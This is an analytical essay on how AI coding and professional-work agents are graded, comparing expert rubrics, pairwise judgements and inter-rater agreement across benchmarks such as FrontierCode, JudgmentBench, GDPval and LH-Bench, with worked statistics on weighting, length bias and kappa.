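It is harder to know whether anyone will make such a change. The task says that warnings must always go to standard error, so a future maintainer would first have to drop a requirement that the current maintainer wrote down. But the function might later add a colour or the time to each message, and the stray line would miss that too. A stricter reader could say that the patch fails to follow the instructions whatever changes later, because the agent was supposed to use the function for the whole warning and used it for only half.

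*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) contains a similar criterion, which fails a patch for putting the same checks in two places because the copies "can drift". Both rubrics count a predicted maintenance problem as a fault in the current code.

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) suggests a way to test such forecasts. The researchers split a job into two changes, have a human or an agent write the first and an agent write the second, and count how often the finished code solves the original problem. For `LOG_WARNING`, researchers could give each version to a group of programmers or agents, ask them to send all warnings to a file, and count how many leave a line behind. This would show how easily they miss the stray line. To learn how often projects change where their warnings go, researchers would have to look at the histories of many real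 projects.

If 5% of projects made the change within five years, and half of the programmers who made it missed the stray line, the fault would appear in 2.5% of projects. Two maintainers could accept that figure and still disagree about whether it justifies rejecting a patch that works.

### Testing the rubric before the agents do

Lu and colleagues found prompt-based criteria much harder to check than ordinary tests. Two correct patches can deserve different scores, so the team had to check whether the better solutions in each group scored higher. Each task's author first wrote down the reason for every criterion.

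The author then posed as a lazy or hostile programmer and looked for a wrong or incomplete solution that would still pass, and Devin, Cognition's own coding agent, looked for others. The author also wrote a valid solution quite unlike the official one; if it failed, the rubric was too rigid. The author then designed four more solutions to earn different scores between 0 and 100%. An experienced contributor reviewed the task, often sending it back several times, and a Cognition researcher did the final review. For a random subset of tasks, researchers also solved the problem themselves to see whether the instructions were clear and the grading fair.

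These checks should catch many careless mistakes. They are less likely to catch a preference that the author doesn't recognise as one, because the same person writes the rubric and the solutions that test it. An author who thinks there is only one proper way to write a long warning is unlikely to offer another as a valid alternative. Similarly, the four graded solutions show that the rubric reproduces the author's own ranking. The reviewers may object, but they see the author's rubric before forming a view.

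A second rubric by someone who hasn't seen the first would be a better check. For software documentation, *DoGBench* (2026) had maintainers and AI agents write rubrics for the same 23 changes without seeing each other's work. The agents' rubrics covered 90.9% of the maintainers' 242 criteria, but the maintainers' rubrics covered only 59.8% of the agents' 361. Of 137 criteria that the maintainers had left out, 76 were routine or defensive checks that reviewers often don't bother to state. When experts later read the agents' rubrics, they often agreed with criteria they hadn't thought of. So a rubric can leave out things its own author wants. *DoGBench* also found that maintainers' editorial priorities differed from one another, which a single maintainer's rubric wouldn't show.

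Lu and colleagues say that "any PR that satisfies these standards would actually be approved" under the finished rubrics. Even if that is true, FrontierCode also depends on the reverse, that maintainers would reject any patch that fails a blocker. The changes that the projects had already merged would be a useful test, because if many of them would score zero, the rubrics are stricter than the projects are in practice. Lu and colleagues don't report how those changes would score. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that in 60% of the original benchmark's tasks, the official solution differs from the merged change, partly because audits found faults in the merged version.

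### What the 81% figure counts

Cognition says this process made FrontierCode's grading much more accurate. Lu and colleagues describe the improvement twice as an 81% lower rate of false positives than SWE-Bench Pro, and once as 81% fewer misclassifications than "other leading benchmarks". A false positive is a wrong solution that passes. Misclassifications also include false negatives, which are correct solutions that fail.

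The two claims differ because a benchmark can reduce its false positives just by failing more patches. Suppose one benchmark passes 80 of 100 patches, 10 of them wrongly, and a stricter one passes 20 of 100, 2 of them wrongly. False positives fall from 10% to 2% of all patches, a reduction of 80%, but only from 12.5% to 10% of the patches that passed. Lu and colleagues don't say which share they mean.

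They also say that the figure comes from an analysis of agents' attempts, but they don't say who decided which attempts were correct. This may not matter much for simple mistakes. If a patch passes the tests and then crashes, anyone can see that the grading was wrong, and the researchers may well have prevented many such cases by trying to cheat their own rubrics.

The figure is harder to interpret for quality. Claude's `LOG_WARNING` patch behaves correctly but scores zero. This is a false negative if "correct" means that the program does what it should, and the blocker is designed to produce it. If "correct" instead means that a maintainer would merge the patch, someone had to judge what the maintainer would merge. If that was the rubric's author or a researcher following the rubric, the rubric was tested against itself, and a low error rate would be unsurprising. A convincing test would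 follow METR's approach and have other maintainers of the same projects review the patches without seeing the rubrics or the scores.

SWE-Bench Pro has also changed since Cognition made the comparison. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes an audit and repair of the benchmark. The researchers found some of the faults by inspecting the tasks. They found 39 more faulty tasks by examining strong agents' failed attempts, and some of these tasks had tests that rejected reasonable solutions. They rewrote the instructions and left the tests unchanged. To check that the new instructions were sufficient, they had someone who had not seen the original solution solve the task again.

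FrontierCode's adaptive method does the opposite and changes the test to suit the patch. Both approaches have drawbacks. If the jsonschema task told the agent to put every line of a warning through `LOG_WARNING`, nobody could call the blocker unfair. But the task would no longer test whether an agent can work out what a maintainer wants from a short request, which is part of what Cognition set out to measure.

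### Weights are preferences too

The two rubrics for the calendar task showed that changing the weights can reverse a ranking. With only two criteria, it is easy to calculate the weight at which this happens. Suppose agent A scores 0.80 on correctness and 0.50 on style, while agent B scores 0.70 on correctness and 0.80 on style. If correctness has weight *w* and style has weight 1 − *w*, A's total is 0.80*w* + 0.50(1 − *w*) and B's is 0.70*w* + 0.80(1 − *w*).

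| Weight of correctness | Weight of style | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

A's lead is 0.40*w* − 0.30, which is positive only if *w* is above 0.75. More tests and better graders would make the four scores more precise, but they wouldn't determine whether *w* should be 0.70 or 0.80. One maintainer might choose 0.80 because users depend on her program, and another 0.70 because volunteers have to read the code.

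*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) criticises earlier researchers for not asking whether a rubric identifies a winner. If a rubric lists correctness and style without weights, an agent that is better on both wins under any positive weights, but the rubric doesn't rank two agents that are each better on one. A grader who names a winner anyway has chosen the weights without saying so, which the paper calls "silent value completion".

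A decision can also gain unintended weight when several criteria cover it. If one criterion requires the agent to use the calendar's existing date function and another forbids duplicated logic, an agent that writes its own date function loses marks twice for one decision. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) avoids this by scoring each medical claim only once within a question, and by merging or splitting criteria that overlapped.

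### Writing down how to do the work

FrontierCode's rubrics describe what an acceptable patch looks like. For *LH-Bench*, Gupta and Chandwani (2026) instead asked experts to describe how to do the job. In one part of the benchmark, agents turn 33 designs from Figma, a program for designing screens, into working web pages. Four experienced engineers wrote a file called SKILL.md, which lists the steps to follow and the mistakes to avoid. The agent reads the file while it works, and AI graders later use rubrics based on the same steps.

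The engineers tried to tie each mark to something a grader could see in the record of the agent's work. For example, a web page's colours and spacing can be kept in one central file, and an agent has to create that file before it builds the parts of the page to earn 4 out of 5 for this part of the job. A grader can check the order in the record, but the choice of that order as the right one is the engineers' view. An agent that produced an identical page in another order would lose marks.

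Gupta and Chandwani had three AI graders mark the same 92 attempts twice, once with the experts' rubrics and once with rubrics written by a language model. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when graders agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.60 with the experts' rubrics and 0.46 with the model's. Gupta and Chandwani conclude that expert instructions make AI graders more reliable.

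The comparison supports a narrower conclusion, because the rubrics differed in more than who wrote them. The experts wrote four rubrics that described visible events, while the model wrote eight that used vague labels from "Inadequate" to "Expert". A language model might have done as well if asked for four rubrics about visible events. The improvement also came almost entirely from one grader, Gemini. Agreement between the Claude and GPT graders rose only from 0.63 to 0.64.

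Better agreement among the AI graders did not bring them close to a human expert's judgement. One expert made 135 pairwise comparisons of the finished pages without knowing which agent had made each page. On individual attempts, agreement between the expert and the graders was only 0.08 for the quality of the page and 0.06 for the process. The low figure for the page is more serious, because the graders were judging the same thing as the expert, whereas a sound process can still produce a page that someone dislikes. The expert and the graders did agree that Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, came last of the three main agents.

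LH-Bench also shows that weights don't always matter. The engineers gave the four parts of the process weights of 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, scored 3.27 out of 5 and OpenAI's Codex scored 3.16. Codex scored 0.12 points higher on inspecting the design, and Claude Code scored 0.24 points higher on each of the other three parts. If inspection has weight *v*, Claude Code's lead is 0.24(1 − *v*) − 0.12*v*, so Codex overtakes it only when *v* is more than two-thirds, and few engineers would want a weight that high. The small number of tasks is a bigger worry, since each score has a margin of about 0.15 points either way.

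Gupta and Chandwani also had agents try three of the tasks without the instructions. Codex's process score was 0.87 points higher with the instructions than without them, Claude Code's 0.15 and Gemini CLI's 0.05. Part of the difference comes from the grading, which rewarded steps that the uninstructed agents had not been told about. But only two of the seven uninstructed attempts produced a page that could be put online, which suggests that the instructions contained useful knowledge as well as the engineers' habits. Seven attempts are too few to show how much of each they contained, and Gupta and Chandwani treat the result as preliminary.

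LH-Bench therefore tests how well an agent follows preferences that an expert has written out for it, while FrontierCode tests how well it works out many expert preferences for itself.

### Where criteria come from

*How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) classifies the criteria in agent rubrics along four axes: roughly, what part of the work a criterion examines (evaluation surface), how it is checked (verification mechanism), how the result affects the score (scoring semantics) and where the criterion came from (criterion origin). The paper treats these axes as independent, which fits the examples above. A maintainer's taste can become a style check that a program runs or a description that an AI grader reads, and either one can count for two points or block the whole patch.

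Knowing where a criterion came from helps a reader decide what would count as a good objection to it. In the clinical benchmark, specialists wrote the criteria, but each medical claim had to cite at least one source, and the wording had to match the strength of the evidence. A doctor who disagrees can check the cited source. No source would settle a disagreement about how a long warning should be written, though the project's existing code might show what its programmers usually do.

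A professional standard can contain preferences even when it looks like settled knowledge. *AD4EDU* (2026) found this in audio descriptions of university lectures for blind and partially sighted students, by comparing a rubric based on accessibility standards with the choices of human raters. One criterion concerned words such as "this" and "here", which don't help a listener who can't see what the lecturer is pointing to. Where the raters had a preference on that criterion, the rubric matched it 89.1% of the time. On length, the rubric matched their preference only 16.5% of the time, because the standard penalises long descriptions and the raters tended to prefer them.

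*AD4EDU* proposes treating the rule about pointing words as a firm requirement, conventions such as terminology as professional defaults that can change, and length as each user's choice. The same three categories would suit a maintainer's rubric. Keeping the calendar from crashing is a firm requirement, and using its existing date function is a default that the project could revise. The right amount of detail in the report may depend on who will read it.

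Steunebrink also argues that benchmark makers should publish diagnostic results as well as an average. If they published the result and origin of each criterion, a company that didn't share a maintainer's tastes could drop the criteria based on those tastes and recalculate the score with its own weights.

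## Do experts judge better with a checklist or by comparing two results?

A maintainer who writes a rubric has to weight her preferences before she sees the work. In a pairwise comparison, she only has to look at two patches for the calendar program and say which she would rather merge. The benchmark's makers then need a way to turn many such choices into a score.

### From choices to a scale

*A Law of Comparative Judgment* (Thurstone, 1927) gives a way to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting, by comparing samples in pairs. Someone who compares the same two samples many times won't always choose the same one, because her impression of each sample varies. Thurstone used this inconsistency to measure how far apart the two samples seem to her. If she prefers sample A to sample B 99% of the time, she must see A as much better, and if she prefers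 it 55% of the time, the two must be close. In the simplest version of his law, a preference of 70% puts the samples about 0.74 units apart, where one unit is the standard deviation of her impressions of a single sample.

Researchers now often use a similar model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each agent *i* a strength *a_i*, and the probability that a judge prefers *i*'s work to *j*'s is

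P(*i* beats *j*) = exp(*a_i*) / (exp(*a_i*) + exp(*a_j*)).

Solving this for the difference in strength gives *a_i* − *a_j* = ln(P / (1 − P)). If agent A wins 70% of its comparisons with agent B, the difference is ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. Many public rankings of AI models use the Elo scale from chess, which multiplies this difference by about 174, so A would lead by 147 points.

The model also predicts the results of comparisons that nobody has made. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats a third agent, C, 70% of the time. The differences add up to 1.69, so A should beat C about 84% of the time. If judges then prefer C to A, no single scale can describe their choices. That could happen if they judge some pairs on correctness and others on style.

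Only the differences between agents' strengths matter, so adding 100 to every strength wouldn't change the predictions. *FigmaEval* (2026), a benchmark in which professional designers compare agents' screen designs, adds a constant to set the displayed baseline, which doesn't affect the ranking. It can count a tie as half a win for each side. Its software skips pairs whose order already follows from a reviewer's earlier choices, but these inferred results aren't counted as extra votes.

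Thurstone set two conditions for his method that matter for benchmarks. First, the judges must be told what quality to compare, since one maintainer asked which patch is "better" may think of speed and another of readability. Second, pooling several people's choices is safe only if the group isn't split by prejudices for or against particular features. Suppose 70% of maintainers always prefer agent A's style and 30% always prefer agent B's. The model gives A the same 147-point lead as if every maintainer preferred A's work seven times out of ten. A maintainer in the minority who relied on the score would choose the wrong agent for her project.

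### A working year for each model

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of office and professional work, used pairwise comparison on a large scale. It covers 44 occupations, and professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built its 1,320 tasks from work they had done. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours.

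People from the relevant occupation graded the public tasks. They received the original request, any reference files, and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, then ranked the work and explained their choices. The main score is how often a model's work beats or ties with a human professional's. OpenAI collected three attempts per task from each model and had three people grade each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model across all 220 tasks. A comparison took over an hour on average, and 109 minutes when the grader was new to the task. Grading one model therefore takes about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work.

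Two experts who graded the same piece of work agreed 71% of the time. Identical verdicts count as full agreement, and opposite preferences, one for the model and one for the human, count as none. If one expert had a preference and the other called a tie, they count as half in agreement. Two graders who chose randomly between the model and the human, with no ties, would agree 50% of the time.

OpenAI removed the models' names from the file names but did not change the style or content, so graders may sometimes have guessed whose work they were reading. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

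The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons. That score dates from 2025 and doesn't show how well current agents perform. A win rate also counts every loss equally, whether the work contains a dangerous mistake or is usable but slightly weaker than the human's. In a follow-up study, Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate how bad GPT-5's losing work was. The experts most often rated it acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated it bad or catastrophic in about 29% of ratings, including about 3% catastrophic, and better than the human's in 23%.

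### Thirty legal tasks, judged both ways

GDPval's results can't settle whether comparisons work better than rubrics. That would require experts to grade the same work both ways, and researchers to know independently which work is better. If researchers treated the experts' comparisons as the truth, comparisons would be more accurate by definition, and the same goes for rubrics.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, tried to avoid this circle by producing work of known quality. They took 30 tasks from the legal AI company Harvey, such as drafting questions for a first client interview or making an indemnity clause more favourable to one side. Claude Opus 4.6 answered each task at three levels, with instructions to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in depth of analysis, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, willingness to take a position, and handling of ambiguity.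 They generated 50 answers for each task and level so that the result wouldn't depend on one unusually good or bad answer.

They then recruited 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. For one task, a lawyer scored an answer from each level using Harvey's rubric, written by legal experts. For the next, the lawyer compared three such answers in pairs and had to pick a winner each time. No lawyer used both methods on the same task. The study collected 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

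| Result | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, averaged over tasks | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single judgements that favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

For the rubrics, a "single judgement" in the second row means that one lawyer gave more points to the answer from the higher level, with ties counting as half. Comparisons did better than rubrics on both measures and took about 40% as long. The 95% interval for the difference in the second row runs from 6.7 to 18.6 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. AI graders showed the same pattern.

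### Many weak verdicts make a strong one

The rubrics look almost useless on the first measure and are 13 points behind on the second. The results differ because Yang and colleagues pooled the lawyers' judgements before calculating the rank correlation.

With three levels, the correlation is 1 if the pooled order is right, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped, and −1 if the order is reversed. Random orders average 0. An average of 0.908 is about what we would see if 25 tasks had the right order and five had two neighbouring levels swapped.

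Pooling modestly accurate individual judgements can produce a nearly perfect ranking. On average, 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels for each task. If each lawyer independently has a 67% chance of choosing the higher level, the majority will choose it about 93% of the time. If the chance is only 54%, the majority will choose it about 63% of the time. The actual results were close to these figures. The pooled comparisons put "good" above "intermediate" in 93% of tasks, "excellent" above "good" in 83%, and "excellent" above "intermediate" in 97%. The average rubric scores gave the same orderings in 60%, 53% and 57% of tasks.

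More lawyers would probably have brought the comparison results still closer to the intended order, but they might not have improved the rubric results. Averaging over more graders reduces the effect of individual errors, but it can't separate excellent answers from good ones if the rubric gives both the same points. Harvey's rubrics seem to have had this problem. When Yang and colleagues looked at individual criteria that award points, about three-quarters of the comparisons between quality levels were ties. Removing the deductions for faults hardly changed the lawyers' results.

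The right measure depends on how the verdicts will be used. Pooling can help a benchmark that ranks agents from thousands of comparisons. A law firm that asks one partner to choose between two drafts has only one verdict, so the 67% is a better guide to what it should expect.

The lawyers also often disagreed with each other. Yang and colleagues compared each lawyer's choice with the majority choice of the other lawyers who had compared the same two levels on the same task, and the choices matched in 66.2% of cases. Two lawyers favoured the same level only 55.3% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable with GDPval's 71%, because the lawyers usually saw different answers from the same level, while OpenAI's graders judged the same work.

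### The longer answer usually won

The most serious objection to the result concerns length. Claude wrote more when its instructions asked for excellence, and in the typical task its excellent answers were about twice as long as its intermediate ones. The answer from the higher level was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, so always choosing the longer answer would have identified the higher level far more often than the lawyers did.

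Yang and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 12 of the lawyers judged 300 pairs again. Claude rewrote the weaker answer in each pair to be longer than the excellent one by as much as it had been shorter, while the excellent answer stayed the same. If the excellent answer had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,400, the new target was 2,600. The lawyers had preferred the excellent answer in 70.3% of these pairs before the change, and they preferred it in 43.7% afterward.

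To estimate how much of the original preference went with length, Yang and colleagues assumed that being longer had helped the excellent answer as much as being shorter now hurt it. Let *L* be the effect of length and *Q* the effect of everything else, both in percentage points. Then

50 + *Q* + *L* = 70.3 and 50 + *Q* − *L* = 43.7,

which gives *L* = 13.3 and *Q* = 7.0. The original advantage over chance was 20.3 points, and length accounts for about 66% of it. With only 12 lawyers the estimate is rough, and its 95% interval runs from about 44% to 94%.

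This calculation suggests that the lawyers would have preferred the excellent answer 57% of the time if the two answers had been equally long. That is not far above the rubrics' 54.2%, so length could account for most of the advantage of comparisons. But the lawyers didn't score the new answers with the rubrics. Longer answers also have more chances to meet a rubric's criteria, so the rubrics' figure might have fallen too if the answers had been equally long.

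The experiment does not prove that the lawyers were biased. A longer legal memo may cover an exception that a client would want to know about and that a shorter memo leaves out. Claude may have improved some of the weaker answers when it expanded them. There is also some evidence against a simple preference for length. In the original comparisons, lawyers chose the higher level 64.0% of the time when the difference in length was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest. However, they may have responded to which answer was longer without caring much about the size of the difference.

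It is also uncertain how much better the "excellent" answers were. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience judged that the differences resembled those between junior lawyers' drafts, but this was one person's view of the method. The most experienced participants, those with 20 or more years in practice, chose the higher level least often, 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The senior group had only seven people, so this difference may be due to chance. If it isn't, the senior lawyers either were worse judges or valued something other than what the instructions had varied, and the study cannot show which.

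The design also meant that lawyers rarely had to rely on preference. Claude's instructions raised or lowered all six qualities together, so an excellent answer should have been better in every respect, and a lawyer didn't have to decide whether precision mattered more than depth. Real drafts, like real patches, are often better in one way and worse in another, so a judge comparing them has to weigh the qualities against each other. Yang and colleagues tested answers with mixed qualities only on an AI grader, where comparisons kept a similar lead.

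Finally, the study tested only one set of rubrics, which Harvey's experts had written to mark legal work, not to separate these three levels. Rubrics can vary a lot in how well they work, as the two sets in LH-Bench did. JudgmentBench is therefore good evidence that an expert-written rubric can miss differences that experts notice, but weak evidence that every rubric would.

### Reasons, anchors and partial credit

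A rubric also records which criteria a result failed, which a comparison alone doesn't. If the calendar's maintainer rejects a patch because it ignores the existing date function, the rubric shows the agent's developers that fault, and they can work on it. If they learned only that the maintainer preferred the other patch, they wouldn't know what to fix. GDPval's graders wrote down their reasons, which helped OpenAI find out why models lost, but the win rate doesn't take those reasons into account.

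A comparison also always produces a winner, even if both patches crash. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with Chinese paintings in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*. Fifteen experts, five for each of three kinds of painting, rated 150 works from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and brush technique, and also compared them in pairs. The experts' rankings agreed more closely when based on comparisons. Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for identical rankings, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The advantage tended to be larger for more subjective qualities, and it remained when the researchers used equal numbers of judgements.

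But the comparisons didn't show how good any painting was, or whether the best landscape was better than the best flower painting. Zhao and colleagues solved this by using paintings whose ratings the experts largely agreed on as fixed points on the five-point scale. They then used the comparisons to order the other paintings around these fixed points. With the fixed points, two ways of calculating scores from the same comparisons differed by an average of 0.16 points, compared with 0.28 without them. A software benchmark could do something similar by including a few patches that every maintainer considers just good enough to merge. An agent's strength would then show whether its work was acceptable as well as whether it was better than a rival's.

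However, comparing paintings takes many more judgements than rating them. For each quality, an expert gave 50 ratings but made 612 comparisons, about half of the 1,225 possible pairs among 50 paintings. A rubric also lets a grader score a new piece of work without comparing it with others.

*BankerToolBench* (2026) also supports using rubrics. In this benchmark of investment banking tasks, bankers compared pairs of AI-written documents without knowing which models had produced them, and the researchers checked the bankers' choices against rubric scores. For one pair of models, the scores matched the bankers' preferences about accuracy much better than their preferences about formatting. The researchers intended this, because their senior banking advisers wanted technical correctness to count far more than presentation. A rubric applies the same weighting to every document, whereas a banker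 comparing two documents decides each time how much formatting should count, and may decide differently from one comparison to the next. The rubric also gives partial credit to a document that isn't ready for a client but would save a banker some work.

Experts can combine the two methods. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators judge the same translations in three ways. In the first, they saw one translation at a time and marked each error by type and severity. In the second, they saw two side by side and only said which was better. In the third, they saw two side by side and marked the errors in both. The table shows how well the translators agreed, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

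| Languages | One at a time, errors marked | Side by side, choice only | Side by side, errors marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.218 | 0.238 | 0.251 |
| English to German | 0.235 | 0.240 | 0.359 |

Comparison alone improved agreement only slightly. Combining it with error marking worked better, especially for German, though agreement remained low throughout. Seeing both translations also made the translators more consistent. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, translators marked it in the same place in both 68% of the time if they saw the translations side by side, but only 27% of the time if they saw them separately. Song and colleagues suggest that marking errors makes it clearer what the choice depends on, whereas a translator who only picks a winner has to weigh accuracy and style at once. Choosing without marking errors cost about a third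 less, and all three methods ranked the translation systems stably. Benchmark developers who need only a ranking might reasonably use the cheaper method. If they also want to know what went wrong, it makes sense to give the maintainer both patches and a list of things to look for.

### When a simple formula beats the expert

A much older body of research seems to favour checklists. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions about people with those of a fixed rule. Grove and Meehl (1996) report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that, after they corrected the score of one study, the rule did at least as well as the experts in every case.

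Some of the rules were very simple. In a 1928 study of about 3,000 prisoners on parole, the sociologist Ernest Burgess looked at 21 facts about each man, such as his age and previous offences, and gave him one point for each fact that experts considered favourable. Three prison psychiatrists predicted success slightly better than this score, but they were much worse at predicting failure and left many cases undecided. In 1943 another researcher compared college counsellors with an equation that used only an aptitude test and school grades. The counsellors also had other tests, a long questionnaire and an interview with each student. They predicted women's college grades about as well as the equation did, but were less accurate for men.

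Later studies confirmed the pattern. Grove and Meehl report on 136 of them, on subjects from medical diagnosis to the bankruptcy of firms. The rule was clearly better in 64, the experts were clearly better in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. The experts had more information than the rule in most of the studies, and they never had less. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), which gives the full analysis, found that rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Neither the kind of judge nor the judge's experience changed the result.

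The older studies all had an outcome to predict, such as whether a prisoner broke the terms of his parole or what grades a student had at the end of the year, so researchers could see who had been right. When a maintainer prefers one working patch to another, there may be no later event that could prove her wrong. Thurstone noted this about his own method in *Three Psychophysical Laws*, where he wrote that comparative judgements have no objective criterion of correctness, and that his proportions count similar judgements rather than correct ones. The older studies therefore don't establish that benchmarks should trust rubrics over experts' overall impressions, and JudgmentBench suggests that they should trust the impressions more.

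This doesn't fully resolve the conflict, because JudgmentBench did have an outside standard, the intended order of the three levels, and the fixed rule still did worse. However, the rules in the older studies used facts chosen because they seemed relevant to the outcome, and in the best ones researchers had calculated the weights from past cases. Nobody had fitted Harvey's rubrics to the three levels. The psychiatrists and counsellors were also judging one person at a time, so their failures are weak evidence about how well experts compare two things.

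Pooled comparisons also differ from a psychiatrist's hunch. Each lawyer forms an overall impression, but the Bradley–Terry formula combines all the lawyers' impressions in the same way every time. Grove and Meehl describe a rule that also relied on impressions. It used 30 ratings, some of them highly interpretive, to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock treatment, and the researcher had set the weights by judgement. Among the patients who recovered fully, the rule had predicted the result correctly for 90%, compared with 52% for the psychiatrists' overall judgement. The rule resembles a rubric in which experts judge each criterion and a formula adds up the marks.

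For a software benchmark, the better method depends partly on whether an objection is a prediction or a preference. If a maintainer rejects a patch because she expects it to cause faults later, the older studies give good reason to think a rule based on a few features of the code would predict those faults at least as well as she does. But if she rejects it because she dislikes the way it writes a long warning, the only thing to predict is what she and other maintainers would choose.

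Researchers could also use a rule to weight the criteria, based on evidence from comparisons. In the earlier example with two criteria, agent B's better style outweighed agent A's lead on correctness only if correctness had a weight below 0.75. If maintainers who see both agents' work usually choose B's, a rubric that gives correctness a weight of 0.80 doesn't represent their preferences. With enough such comparisons, researchers could estimate the weights from the maintainers' choices instead of asking one person to invent them. They could then test whether the rubric predicts the maintainers' choices in comparisons that weren't used to estimate the weights.

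## How far do experts agree, and what does their disagreement do to a score?

Researchers can learn a rubric's weights from maintainers' choices only if the maintainers make roughly the same choices. If one maintainer of the calendar program would merge a patch and another would reject it, the patch's score depends partly on which of them the benchmark's makers happened to ask.

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of verdicts on which judges match. Two examples are GDPval's 71% and the 66.2% of choices in which JudgmentBench's lawyers sided with the majority. Such figures are hard to interpret alone, because two judges who never looked at the work would also agree some of the time.

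### Agreement by luck

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p_o* − *p_e*) / (1 − *p_e*).

Here *p_o* is the observed agreement, and *p_e* is the agreement expected by chance if each judge gave each verdict at her usual rate without looking at the work. If two maintainers review the same 200 patches and agree on 142 of them, *p_o* is 71%.

| | Each accepts half the patches | Each accepts 80% |
|---|---|---|
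| Both accept | 71 | 131 |
| Both reject | 71 | 11 |
| They disagree | 58 | 58 |
| Raw agreement | 71% | 71% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 68% |
| Kappa | 0.42 | 0.09 |

If each maintainer accepts half the patches, chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, and kappa is (0.71 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.42. If each accepts 80%, chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and kappa is (0.71 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.09. At that rate, each maintainer rejects 40 of the 200 patches, but they both reject only 11 of the same ones, compared with 8 expected by chance. GDPval counts some ties as half an agreement, so its 71% doesn't convert exactly into either kappa value.

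Some statisticians consider kappa too harsh when one verdict is much more common than the other. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that summarise clinical research, also reports another coefficient, Gwet's AC1, because answers meet most of its criteria. In the 80% example, AC1 puts chance agreement at only 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, which gives a coefficient of 0.57. Two careful judges can get a low kappa simply because they saw few bad patches. But if a benchmark needs judges to pick out the bad patches, kappa is more useful, because its low value reflects how rarely these two maintainers pick the same ones.

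Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two judges who sort work into categories. Krippendorff's alpha can handle any number of judges, missing grades, and ordered scales, where the gap between a 4 and a 5 counts as a smaller disagreement than the gap between a 1 and a 5. For numerical scores, researchers often use an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the pieces of work. *EvidenceAgentBench* reports an intraclass correlation of 0.43 for clinicians' ratings of language models' answers in MedHELM, a collection of medical tests.

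### Two committees for the same paper

Some of the best evidence on expert agreement comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. In 2014 and 2021, its organisers sent a random tenth of the submitted papers to two independent committees. On each committee, nearly every paper had at least three reviewers and a more senior researcher who recommended a decision. The organisers published the 2014 results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) and the 2021 results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023).

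| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers compared | 166 | 882 |
| Committees made different decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Different decisions expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Kappa, calculated from these figures | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about half | 50.6% |

In 2021 the committees agreed on 77% of the papers, yet each rejected about half of what the other accepted, because most of the papers they agreed on were ones both rejected. The 77% includes 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Excluding those raises the disagreement from 23% to 26.6%. METR's maintainers were less severe, accepting 68% of patches that their projects had already merged, but they were judging a different kind of work.

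The committees agreed least about which papers were best. They chose 29 and 25 papers for special presentations, and only 3 were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculate that a conference accepting only such papers would have been 8% more consistent than chance. A benchmark that gives credit only for outstanding work may have the same problem.

Many of the disputes were close. The senior researchers had marked some decisions as ones that could go either way, and counting those as agreements lowers the rate of disagreement to 16.0%. Research papers also differ from patches because reviewers have to judge novelty and importance as well as correctness. But each decision came from several experts who had discussed the paper, whereas the judge of an agent's work often decides alone.

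### Physicians with a checklist

One might expect experts to agree more when the criteria are more specific. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well language models answer questions about health. Physicians wrote its criteria, and for part of the data physicians also judged whether a model's reply met each one. Their task resembles that of a maintainer checking a patch against a rubric, although HealthBench doesn't test agents.

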